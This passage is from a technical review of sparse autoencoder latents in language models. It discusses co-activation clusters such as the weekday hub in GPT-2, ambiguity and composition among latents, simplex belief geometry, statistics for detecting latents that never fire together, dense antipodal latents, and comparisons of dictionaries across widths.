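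### Weekdays with and without a space

The weekday cluster comes from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, where the activation vector contains little besides the token itself and its position. The cluster has eight latents. Seven "spokes" each respond to one day, and a "hub" has an edge to every spoke. For Friday, the pattern looks like this:

| Token | Friday latent | Hub latent |
|---|---|---|
| " Friday" | Full strength | Silent |
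| " Fri" | Weaker | Silent |
| "Friday" | About half strength | About half strength |

The two latents together identify both the day and the form of the token, but neither is enough alone. Weak activation of the Friday latent could mean either a short form or a missing space, and the hub fires for every day of the week.

If the hub represented only the missing space, the Friday latent would stay at full strength on "Friday". Its activation drops by about half, so the hub probably also carries some general weekday content, which would let the Friday latent contribute less. This would also explain why the hub is misleading when examined alone. The text that activates it most strongly is mostly about Tuesday, so a researcher labelling latents one at a time would mistake it for a second Tuesday latent.

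The months behave the same way, except that their cluster lacks the latent for May. GPT-2's dictionary has this latent, but it has no strong edges, perhaps because "May" is also a verb. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs in this layer for British and American spelling ("ise" and "ize"), words ending in "ist" and "ism", and singular and plural names of nationalities, such as "German" and "Germans".

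In the PCA plot, the days also form a ring in weekly order, much like the circle that Engels and colleagues found. If each spoke fires only on its own day, and at about the same strength, the firing pattern can't explain this order, because every pair of days has activations that are equally far apart. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a random ring of seven days would match the weekly order only once in 360 times. The order probably comes from faint firing on neighbouring days, or from the decoder directions if the calculation used them.

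The decoder directions contain information about how the model arranges concepts. Bhalla and colleagues plotted their weekday and colour latents for Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. Projecting the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by the decoder directions recovered the continuous shape best, while using the latents' own activations as coordinates recovered it less well. A PCA of latent activations is therefore a poor way to see how the model arranges the concepts, though it is useful for seeing which combinations of latents occur.

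### Position in a URL

In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a cluster of five latents fires on the random-looking strings in social media links, such as "e2zNEIdX" after "twitter.com/". GPT-2 often splits these strings into tokens of one or two characters. The researchers counted how far each single-character token was from the start of the string. In this example, "e" is at position 0 and "z" is at position 2.

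Four of the latents are most active in different stretches of the string, so their relative strengths give a rough position. The fifth fires mostly on lower-case letters. We expect the lower-case latent to fire on the "z" along with one or more of the position latents. The position latents should mostly fire without the lower-case latent on the "N" that follows.

Five latents separate tokens only one character apart in strings of about ten characters, and Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents work in combination. But they point out that a wider dictionary might give each position its own latent, in which case the combination may not reflect anything composite in GPT-2. They planned to compare how accurately a classifier could recover the position from the latents and from GPT-2's raw activations.

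"Combination" seems to describe only part of this cluster. Letter case and position are separate properties, and a token can have any case at any position. Position is a single quantity that increases along the string, and a few latents with overlapping ranges are enough to cover it. Training may favour dividing it this way even when the benefit is small. Michaud and colleagues found that dividing a circle among more latents, each active less often, reduced an autoencoder's total loss only slightly.

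Real dictionaries also seem to use more latents than necessary to represent such shapes. For several continuous concepts in Llama, including dates and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time and measured how much of the shape they could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The number of latents in a cluster therefore doesn't reliably indicate the number of parts in the concept.

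### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues sort most of their clear cases into two kinds, composition and ambiguity. In composition, the combination of active latents carries information that no single latent carries, as with "Friday" and its missing space. In ambiguity, several latents fire weakly because the token could mean several things.

Their best example of composition comes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where a cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A hub latent fires in every case. One spoke latent fires on "some of", another fires on "all of", and both fire on intermediate amounts. The "some of" latent is stronger on "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger on "almost all of". The strengths matter here as well as which latents are active, and a reader could have predicted the result from the two labels alone. A sparser dictionary for the same layer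 has a similar cluster with more sharply separated categories, so the amount of blending depends at least partly on the dictionary.

For ambiguity, the main example is a cluster of five latents for the word "how" in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Different latents are strongest for three uses:

- degree, as in "just how difficult this issue is"
- manner, as in "guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"
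- direct questions, as in "How did you guys meet?"

Between these extremes, the activation splits among several latents. For example, "how I train you" could be part of a question or a statement, and it activates latents for both. The researchers suggest that the split may represent the model's uncertainty between readings.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, though, so its state at "how" can't depend on the later words "I train you". Any uncertainty at that point must be about what comes next, given the earlier words. Those words often make the meaning clear. "Just how" usually introduces a degree and "guidelines on how" a manner, so the latents may respond to those phrases rather than to ambiguity between meanings. They may also respond to capitalization, since all ten printed examples of questions have "How" and all the printed examples of the other two uses have "how".

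A Gemma cluster for possessives has a similar problem. The researchers describe it as separating named people or groups, generic people, and things. For tokens that fall between these categories, one latent weakens roughly linearly as another strengthens. But all eight examples printed for one corner of the plot have a bare apostrophe, including "plaintiffs'" and "Jones'", while all eight for another corner end in "'s", including "Woman's" and "Fisher's". One latent fires on the apostrophe and the other on the "s", so the apparent difference in meaning may partly be a difference in spelling.

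A better test of ambiguity fixes the possible readings in advance. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) does this with garden path sentences, whose openings suggest a structure that later turns out to be wrong. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" leaves only the first reading, and replacing it with "arrived" leaves only the second.

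The researchers estimated how much each latent in dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, pushed the model towards one continuation or the other. They kept 155 influential latents for one type of sentence and 65 for another, then labelled them by hand. Most of the active latents supported one reading, but some supported the other at the same time. This is better evidence that a model can keep two readings open than the latents' positions in a plot, because the researchers sorted the latents by their effect on the output.

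However, the selected latents are only part of the mechanism. On a scale where 1 means the selected latents reproduce the model's behaviour, the two sets scored 0.20 and 3.48. If the model is weighing meanings, the relative strength of the latents should also match the odds it gives to each reading, but Hanna and Mueller didn't test this.

### Hubs and dense graphs

The December 2024 study's lead author later suggested that the shape of a cluster's graph might distinguish composition from ambiguity. In a compositional cluster, the hub is a modifier, such as the missing space, that can occur with any of the spokes, but the spokes exclude each other. The weekday cluster therefore has seven edges, all from the hub. In an ambiguous cluster, any two readings can be hard to tell apart, so nearly every pair of latents has an edge. Eight such latents would have up to 28 edges.

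The URL cluster is a counterexample because it looks compositional, but its graph has no clear hub. If four of its latents tile a range of positions, we wouldn't expect a hub, since each would fire mainly with its neighbours. So the shape of the graph may be better evidence of which latents exclude each other than of why the others fire together.

The method also affects which cluster shapes remain in the graph. Suppose a hub latent fires only together with one of $n$ spokes, and equally often with each. Each spoke then accounts for $1/n$ of the hub's firings, so the Jaccard similarity between the hub and any spoke can't exceed $1/n$. This ceiling is about 0.14 for seven weekdays and 0.08 for twelve months, even if the hub fires every time a spoke does. A cut-off above the ceiling removes all the hub's edges and leaves the spokes isolated. Dense clusters have no such ceiling, because two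 latents that fire on mostly the same tokens can have a Jaccard similarity close to 1.

The activation threshold makes ambiguity harder to detect because it removes some of the weak, shared firing that the researchers interpret as uncertainty. For both reasons, counting the hubs and dense graphs in a dictionary would be a poor way to estimate how common composition and ambiguity are.

### Reading latents one at a time

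Clarke and colleagues conclude that latents remain largely interpretable alone, even inside these clusters. The Friday latent does mean Friday, and the labels of the latents for "some of" and "all of" predict how they combine. Clarke (2024) was less optimistic in an earlier talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, given in October 2024, saying that only a subset of the subspaces make sense from individual latents. The examples support a view between these two. Most spokes are easy to label, but hubs, whose roles depend most on the other latents, can be very misleading.

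A co-activation cluster can also omit the latent that best matches the concept the cluster seems to represent. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, one cluster fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one" or on digits, and the strength of two of its latents tracks the size of the number. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect number words from "one" to "ten". The latent closest to the probe's direction fires most strongly on "one". It was missing from the cluster because it rarely fires with the others, and the researchers suggest absorption as a possible reason.

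### The trouble with striking examples

All these cases come from a search for clusters that make sense. In Gemma, the researchers looked through PCA plots of clusters with five to seven latents and picked out interpretable ones, in what they call a non-exhaustive qualitative search. This is a reasonable way to find what kinds of cluster exist, and the weekday case is detailed enough to be convincing. But it can't show how common such clusters are, and a researcher who looks at many plots, each with several pairs of components to choose from, will sometimes find a pattern that looks meaningful by chance.

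Showing unselected examples is a simple remedy for cherry-picking. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which studies autoencoders whose latents can each cover a whole subspace, plots the first four latents in the dictionary. They are less impressive than hand-picked examples tend to be. One groups tokens around a comma followed by "and", and the paper says that such groupings probably share a subspace without any deeper meaning.

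Selection is a particular problem for the ambiguity reading, because someone who expects ambiguity can see it in almost any token that falls between two clear cases. It would be more convincing to choose clusters by a fixed rule and then test whether the positions between clear cases predict anything.

### Does position in a simplex predict anything?

In-between positions are worth looking for because, in theory, they could represent a model's uncertainty. Suppose that, to predict the next token, a model must infer a hidden state that governs the text. If there are three possible states, the model's belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. Each corner means certainty about one state, and the middle means complete uncertainty. A simplex generalizes this shape to any number of states, with one corner for each. *Simplex Progress Report July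 2025* (2025) reports that when transformers were trained on sequences from a simple process with three hidden states, their activations formed the intricate pattern that the theory predicts inside the triangle.

If the "how" latents do represent the relative weights of different readings, they should form a similar shape. A 2026 study looked for such shapes in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary with an average L0 of about 68. The study grouped latents whose decoder directions lie near a shared subspace, so these groups are not co-activation clusters, although their latents may fire together. A small neural network then fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. In a toy transformer trained on five independent hidden processes, the method found a separate group of latents for each process. In Gemma, it found 13 promising clusters whose fitted simplices had at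 least three corners.

A good geometric fit isn't enough, because latents that each respond to a different concept can also span a triangle. The test therefore uses barycentric coordinates, which describe a point $x$ as a mixture of the corners $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$:

$$x = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + w_3v_3, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad w_1+w_2+w_3 = 1$$

If the mixture matters, the weights $w$ should help predict what the model does. The test compared the weights with the cluster's best single latent as predictors for each of 50 tokens, using the share of variance explained, $R^2$. It did this separately for samples near the corners and samples from the interior.

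Three of the 13 clusters passed the test near the corners, and four passed the test in the interior. Two passed both, so five passed at least one. None of the three null clusters, used as a baseline, passed either test. The table gives results for four of the clusters that passed.

| Cluster | Latents | Samples | $R^2$ from position | $R^2$ from best latent | Tokens on which position did better |
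|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Near corners | 0.612 | 0.539 | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | Near corners | 0.378 | 0.244 | 100% |
| 768_596 | 6 | Near corners | 0.269 | 0.217 | 98% |
| 768_596 | 6 | Interior | −0.003 | 0.093 | 16% |
| 512_504 | 22 | Interior | 0.441 | 0.307 | 100% |

The reported p-values below $10^{-14}$ near the corners don't imply a large effect, because a predictor that does better on all 50 tokens gets a p-value of about $10^{-15}$ even if its margins are tiny. The calculation also treats the 50 comparisons as independent, although they use the same text. The contrast with the null clusters is weak evidence too, because there are only three of them. If the five passes had fallen at random among all 16 clusters, all five would have been among the real clusters about 29% of the time.

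The choice of comparison matters more, because a position in a triangle contains two independent numbers and can draw on every latent in the cluster, while the best latent supplies only one number. Two latents for unrelated concepts could pass the test if each helped to predict the same tokens. So could latents that each cover part of the range of a continuous quantity. Passing shows that the cluster contains information that no single latent has. Showing that the simplex adds something would require its coordinates to do better than two or three latents used together. The author acknowledges a version of this problem for cluster 512_181, whose advantage could come from adding up several overlapping distinctions.

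Cluster 768_596 is an example of this difficulty. From examples near each corner, a language model described the corners roughly as third-person, first-person and second-person text. Grammatical person is a plausible hidden variable, but at each corner one latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activation, and the automatic labels of these three latents refer to programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases. The second-person corner also seems to be a default position without a clear meaning, which would make the cluster closer to a line between two latents than a triangle.

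In the interior of this cluster, where a mixture should matter most, the best latent predicted better than position did. The cluster had the highest score when the author steered the model towards its corners, so it probably affects the output. But the evidence that Gemma uses it to represent a belief about grammatical person is weak.

The author calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text whose hidden state is known. It is hard to check what probabilities a model should assign to each grammatical person at a given token.

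### A hidden variable with known values

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma 2 2B, steering the model along one of eight latents at each token. The eight latents had nearly perpendicular directions and did not co-activate in natural text. A random process chose the latent as if the eight were arranged in a ring, staying on each for about 20 tokens on average before moving to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents, without labels for the active latent.

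A linear readout of this model's activations matched the ideal belief about the active latent with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It picked the right one of the eight latents on 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. A control model was trained on text that jumped to any of the other seven latents with equal probability. Its readout reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and 52% accuracy on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the current state, and knowing the ring added a little.

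This experiment separates two kinds of geometry that are easy to confuse in plots of small clusters. One is the geometry of beliefs, which are points in a simplex and change from token to token. The other is the arrangement of the states themselves, such as the order of weekdays around a ring, which is fixed in the model. A model could track beliefs about the days without placing Monday next to Tuesday.

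To study the arrangement, Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each state and plotted the averages with PCA. The averages formed a ring in the right order, but the plot was misleading because activations just after a change of state still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. This pulls the averages of neighbouring states together even if the model doesn't store them that way. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of state, the ring disappeared.

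Jerpelea did find a ring with a more direct search, which fitted a circle to the eight averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, whereas in the control models it ranked near the middle. The circle explained 38% of the variation between the states, which is modest, since the average over all orders must be two sevenths, or about 29%. Because the eight latents had been unrelated in ordinary text, the ring must come from the order in which the new text moved between them.

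## Latents that avoid firing together

In GPT-2's weekday cluster, no edges connect the latents for different days, because a token names at most one day. A missing edge like this can be as informative as an edge. But most pairs of rare latents never fire together in a sample of ordinary size, even when nothing prevents it.

### How much text it takes to detect an absence

Take latents A and B again, which fire on 10,000 and 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, and suppose they never fire together. Chance predicts 10 joint firings, so the absence is striking, yet phi is only about −0.003. When two firing rates add up to no more than 1, the lowest possible phi is

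$$\phi_{min} = -\sqrt{\frac{p_A\,p_B}{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}}$$

Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens and never fire together have a correlation of −0.01. A rule that keeps only correlations below −0.1 would miss every exclusive pair in which both latents fire on less than 9% of tokens.

Jaccard, Dice and overlap are no better, because they are zero for an exclusive pair and close to zero for most independent pairs. Lift works best because it is 0 for total exclusion and 1 for independence at any firing rate. Dividing phi by the magnitude of its lowest possible value gives lift minus 1.

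A pair of latents can have a measured lift of zero by chance. Let $E = n\,p_A\,p_B$ be the number of joint firings that chance predicts. If tokens were independent, the probability of seeing none would be about $e^{-E}$. For A and B, $E$ is 10 and this probability is about 1 in 22,000, which is convincing if the researcher chose the pair in advance. But if all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents had an $E$ of 10, chance alone would leave about 6,000 of them with no joint firings. To keep the risk of any false exclusion among these pairs below 5%, $E$ has to be about 22.

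| Firing rates | Tokens for one pair chosen in advance ($E=3$) | Tokens for $E=10$ | Tokens when testing every pair ($E=22$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 300,000 | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 3 million | 10 million | 22 million |
| 0.01% and 0.01% | 300 million | 1 billion | 2.2 billion |

These figures apply to pairs that never fire together. When every pair is tested, detecting a pair that fires together half as often as chance predicts requires an $E$ of roughly 130.

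With less text, a count of zero joint firings is very weak evidence that two latents avoid firing together. At the usual 95% level, it rules out only a lift above $3/E$. For example, if two latents each fire once in 10,000 tokens, $E$ is 0.02 in two million tokens, so a count of zero is compatible with a lift of 150, a strong positive association.

The same problem affects Levinson's finding that 75.7% of phi coefficients in a GPT-2 Large dictionary are negative. Any pair of latents that never fires together has a negative phi. If chance predicts 0.28 joint firings per pair, about 76% of independent pairs have none, so a large negative majority doesn't necessarily mean that latents avoid each other.

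Real firings also come in runs, which makes joint counts of zero more common. Suppose A and B fire in runs of 10 tokens, with 1,000 runs for A and 100 for B. The expected number of joint firings by chance is still 10, but they would come from about two overlaps between runs, and the probability of no overlap is about 15%.

Testing a whole group of latents takes less text than testing one pair. Seven weekday latents form 21 pairs, so if each latent fires once in 10,000 tokens, 10 joint firings within the group are expected by chance in about 48 million tokens, instead of the billion needed for one pair. The test is only fair if the researcher picks the group before counting, for instance from the latents' labels.

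### Telling the causes apart

Once the counts do establish an exclusion, there are at least four possible causes.

| Cause | Decoder directions | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts are alternatives, such as two weekdays | No fixed relation | Do both latents fire in the same passages, but on different tokens? |
| A specific latent has absorbed part of a general one | Partly aligned | Is the general latent silent where an independent label says its concept is present? |
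| The two latents encode one signed quantity | Nearly opposite | Are the encoder directions nearly opposite too? |
| The latents compete for places under TopK | No fixed relation | Did the silent latent only just miss the cut-off? |

A slightly negative similarity between decoder directions is not enough to identify a signed quantity, because hedging can also produce one between the latents of anti-correlated features.

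Alternatives and absorption are particularly easy to confuse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why by deriving the properties of a dictionary that minimises the L1 training loss. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active, so a dictionary in which a "labrador" latent always fires alongside a "dog" latent is not optimal. Feature splitting and absorption both remove this overlap by turning the latents into mutually exclusive categories, which are stable under the loss. This kind of training therefore tends to produce exclusive groups, even from concepts that overlap.

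Dorrell checked the rule on a GPT-2 Small dictionary and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text used in training, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for "as" and "like" fired. The test checks for this kind of nesting, so independent latents pass it as easily as exclusive ones. Still, the violations suggest that relations between latents can change on unfamiliar text. Latents that exclude each other because of training may fire together on such text, while latents for Monday and Tuesday should exclude each other in any document.

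TopK competition has a measurable size. If exactly $k$ of $N$ latents fire on every token, all equally often and with no special relationships, the lift of any pair is

$$\frac{(k-1)\,N}{k\,(N-1)} \approx 1-\frac{1}{k}$$

With $k=64$, each pair fires together about 1.6% less often than chance predicts. Competition therefore slightly reduces co-activation across the dictionary, but it doesn't explain well why two fairly common latents never fire together, unless both are usually close to the cut-off. The reduction is even smaller under BatchTopK.

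Pre-activations, the encoder's outputs before the activation function sets most of them to zero, give more detail about a silent latent. Bolik and colleagues interpret a value near zero as weak alignment with the input and a strongly negative value as suppression. A latent that TopK narrowly excluded would have a positive value just below the cut-off, and should fire if the researcher raises $k$ slightly. A value near zero doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because in the toy model of complete absorption, the parent latent's pre-activation is exactly zero when parent and child are both present.

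### Two latents for one signed quantity

Latent activations can't be negative, so one latent can represent movement in only one direction from the decoder bias. If a quantity $x$ varies in both directions around a point $b$, the autoencoder can use two latents with opposite decoder directions:

$$x = b + \max(x-b,\,0) - \max(b-x,\,0)$$

At most one of the two terms is non-zero, so the latents never fire together.

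Dorrell works out when such a pair gives a lower training loss than a single latent. With a weak L1 penalty, the average total activation of two latents is the average distance between $x$ and $b$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median. With a single latent, $b$ has to be at one end of the range. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average activation is 0.5 with one latent and 0.25 with two. But if $x$ is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is the minimum, and a second latent has nothing to represent. A quantity that is active less than half the time therefore gets one latent, while a quantity that is active more often gets an opposite, or antipodal, pair. Dorrell also shows that a clump of extreme values doesn't make a third latent useful.

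Gao and colleagues explained opposing latents differently when they found them among the densest in GPT-2 Small. The less dense latent of each pair seemed uninterpretable, and they conjectured that optimization had failed and this latent was cancelling spurious activations in the denser one. Cancelling requires both latents to fire at once, so counting how often they do can distinguish the two explanations. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite with which they never co-occur. This rules out cancelling for those pairs, though not necessarily for the ones in GPT-2 Small.

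### The dense-latent study

The fuller study, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined these dense latents mainly in JumpReLU dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. To find opposite pairs, the researchers gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big[\cos\big(e_i,e_j\big)\cdot\cos\big(d_i,d_j\big)\Big]$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder direction and $d_i$ the decoder direction. The score is near 1 if another latent's encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite to those of latent $i$. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers looked for such duplicates and found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The relationship between density and antipodality also held in TopK dictionaries for Gemma and GPT-2, so it isn't specific to one way of enforcing sparsity.

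To test whether training creates dense latents, the researchers trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In the original dictionaries, the number of dense latents levelled off early in training and did not fall with longer training.

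The experiment is good evidence that dense latents come from a particular subspace of the model's activations. If training produced them regardless of its input, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions. But the experiment can't show that each dense latent matches a feature, because removing the subspace removes every latent that training could build from it, whether or not that latent matches a feature.

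The researchers then sorted dense latents by what they track.

| Class | How the researchers identified it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation with distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10; text position throughout |
| Context-binding | Steering moves the output towards the concept the latent marked in that text | Mostly in middle layers; the concept changes from text to text |
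| Nullspace | Encoder aligned with directions that barely affect next-token scores directly | Some regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is |
| Alphabet | At least 90% of the most affected output tokens share a first letter | About 20% of dense latents in layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | Firing predictable from whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Mostly in early layers |
| Principal component | Decoder close to the direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair; no clear meaning |

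One opposite pair of context-binding latents in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards one latent of such a pair and had a language model judge whether the continuation resembled that latent's examples. The judge found at most about 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that these directions track whichever concept is active rather than having a fixed meaning, but they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

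Latents with opposite directions do not necessarily represent opposite concepts. *AbsTopK* (2025) motivates signed latents with examples such as positive and negative sentiment, which a non-negative dictionary has to represent with two separate latents. But *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded audit in which a judge could rarely name an opposition, either between the two sides of a signed latent or between near-opposite latents in an ordinary dictionary.

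Their signed dictionaries of 16,384 latents reconstructed activations about as well as non-negative ones twice as wide. Many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, so the similar reconstruction doesn't mean that half the latents there were redundant opposites. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), signed latents cut the reconstruction error by 30–40% on synthetic data but increased it on activations from both real models tested.

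### Does the dense signal belong to the model?

Deng, Jin and colleagues give further evidence that it does in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They added a small linear channel alongside the autoencoder that could carry 24 dimensions with no sparsity limit. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The model also depended heavily on what the channel carried, since removing that content multiplied the next-token loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the 24 directions of greatest variance.

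The workshop abstract reports that the dense subspace stays much the same when training starts from a different random seed, but the individual latents within it do not. A plausible reason, from the fuller study, is that latents from different dense pairs often fire together, so sparsity does little to favour the model's own axes over mixtures of them. Sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents, for instance, are hard to tell apart. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), which studied a different part of a smaller model, found that the most frequently firing latents tended to recur across seeds, with many exceptions.

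The dense subspace is probably in the model, while the axes come from the autoencoder, which splits each one into a positive and a negative half. If so, the latents in an opposite pair exclude each other because latent activations cannot be negative, even when the pair represents a real quantity. However, the researchers explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features.

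This matters for penalties that discourage dense latents. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that such latents might be axes of a real dense subspace, and that splitting them into rarer ones could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. Splitting could also create new pairs of rarer latents that avoid firing together.

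### Few direct searches for exclusive groups

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have searched a language model's whole dictionary specifically for mutually exclusive groups. Bhalla and colleagues came closest. Their clustering can group latents that avoid firing together into the same community, but they were looking for continuous shapes.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) would be a good test for methods that search for mutually exclusive latents. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features arranged in hierarchies, and features with the same parent never occur together. A researcher could check how many of these exclusive groups a method recovers from a trained dictionary's firings, and how many of the groups it reports are products of absorption. In natural text the true groups are unknown, and testing every pair of rare latents would still take billions of tokens.

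## Comparing dictionaries of different width, sparsity and training objective

If a group of latents reflects how the model encodes concepts, some form of it should reappear in other autoencoders trained on the same model, even if their latents divide the concepts differently. Several studies test this by changing the dictionary's width, L0 or training objective.

### Wider dictionaries have smaller clusters

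Clarke and colleagues ran the same analysis on seven dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 49,152 latents. The rate at which pairs of latents fire together fell with every increase in width. Pairs that fire together more often than chance predicts became rarer, and clusters became smaller. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, pairs also fired together less often as width increased. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clusters mainly occur in small dictionaries, whose latents are coarse.

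Part of this decline occurs because wider dictionaries have many more possible pairs, while the number of latents active on a token levels off at about 30. If exactly 30 fired on every token at every width, each token would contain 435 co-firing pairs. The narrowest dictionary has about 295,000 possible pairs and the widest has 1.2 billion, so over two million tokens the average pair would fire together about 3,000 times in the narrowest and less than once in the widest. Clarke and colleagues allow for this by comparing each count with the count expected under independence, but when the expected count is below one, it is hard to tell which pairs really exceed it.

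Feature splitting weakens edges too. Suppose two latents fire on the same 1,000 tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. In a wider dictionary, each splits into four latents that fire on 250 tokens each, and the two splits are independent. Each token still activates two latents, one from each original, but the Jaccard similarity of any such pair is only about 0.14.

The limit of 200 latents also lets the largest cluster contain up to 26% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4% of the widest. For these reasons, the direction of the trend is more informative than its magnitude.

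### Two readings of the decline

The optimistic reading is that co-firing falls with width because wider dictionaries are more accurate. On this view, a narrow dictionary has to cover the model's features with a few general latents, and several of these must fire together to describe a token precisely. A wide dictionary has room for the basic features, which are more independent.

Alternatively, co-firing may fall in wide dictionaries because they replace pairs of latents that fire together with single latents that represent the combination. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

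One proposed test is whether compositional clusters become rarer in larger dictionaries, but both readings predict this, so the test can't distinguish them. Another suggestion is that clusters caused by ambiguity might grow with width, because more of a word's possible meanings get their own latents. A composite latent for each ambiguous combination would be a poor substitute for these separate latents, since it couldn't show how strongly each meaning applies.

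To tell the optimistic reading from the composite one, researchers need to examine the decoder directions of the additional latents in a wide dictionary. These directions should be new under the optimistic reading, whereas many should be approximate sums of the narrow dictionary's directions under the composite reading.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests this with a method called stitching, which moves latents from one dictionary into another. The researchers used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. If $S$ is the set of latents kept from the narrow dictionary and $W$ the set taken from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

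$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j\in W} f_j(x)\,d_j$$

where $b$ is a weighted average of the two decoder biases.

The researchers added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time. Adding a latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent already there. The paper calls these novel latents. Adding a more similar latent, which the paper calls a reconstruction latent, usually increased the error because the dictionary then represented the same content twice.

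By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel, or 43%, and adding all of them cut the error by almost 10%. When the researchers compared dictionaries of equal width, only 6% of latents lacked a counterpart, so most of the difference comes from width. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on tokens where this latent fires than on other tokens, while the wider dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. The narrow dictionary seems to fail to capture something about the phrase, which supports the optimistic reading.

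Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the narrower dictionary. The researchers linked latents from the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded 0.7, and swapped each connected group together. Swapping almost always lowered L0, although most swaps slightly increased the error. If one latent had simply split into several that never fire together, L0 would have stayed the same. A lower L0 means that the replacements describe similar content with fewer active latents. Composite latents would have this effect, but latents that respond to a narrower range of inputs could also lower L0 by avoiding unnecessary firings. Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the narrower dictionary, which is more specific evidence of composites.

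Novel latents raise L0, so the two effects partly cancel. As dictionary width grew from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, the squared error fell from 1.63 to 1.14 while L0 stayed between 42 and 44, so the wider dictionaries were more accurate but used about as many latents per token. The same step-by-step transition also worked between two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the researchers had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4.

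### Taking latents apart

The paper's other method is the meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on another dictionary's decoder directions instead of the model's activations. It rebuilds each direction from a few shared components, called meta-latents. The researchers trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four meta-latents to rebuild each direction.

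A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A rugby latent split into meta-latents for sports activities, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and sports leagues and actions. To test whether such splits make sense more generally, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

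Meta-latents also resemble the latents of narrower dictionaries. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained just the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary are therefore approximate sums of directions that a narrow one can learn, as the composite reading predicts.

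However, the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is much more than chance, since by a rough calculation the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random direction in this space. But the other 45% could include something specific to Einstein that isn't a combination of science, fame and Germany. A model might also have a separate direction for Einstein that lies near the directions for related concepts.

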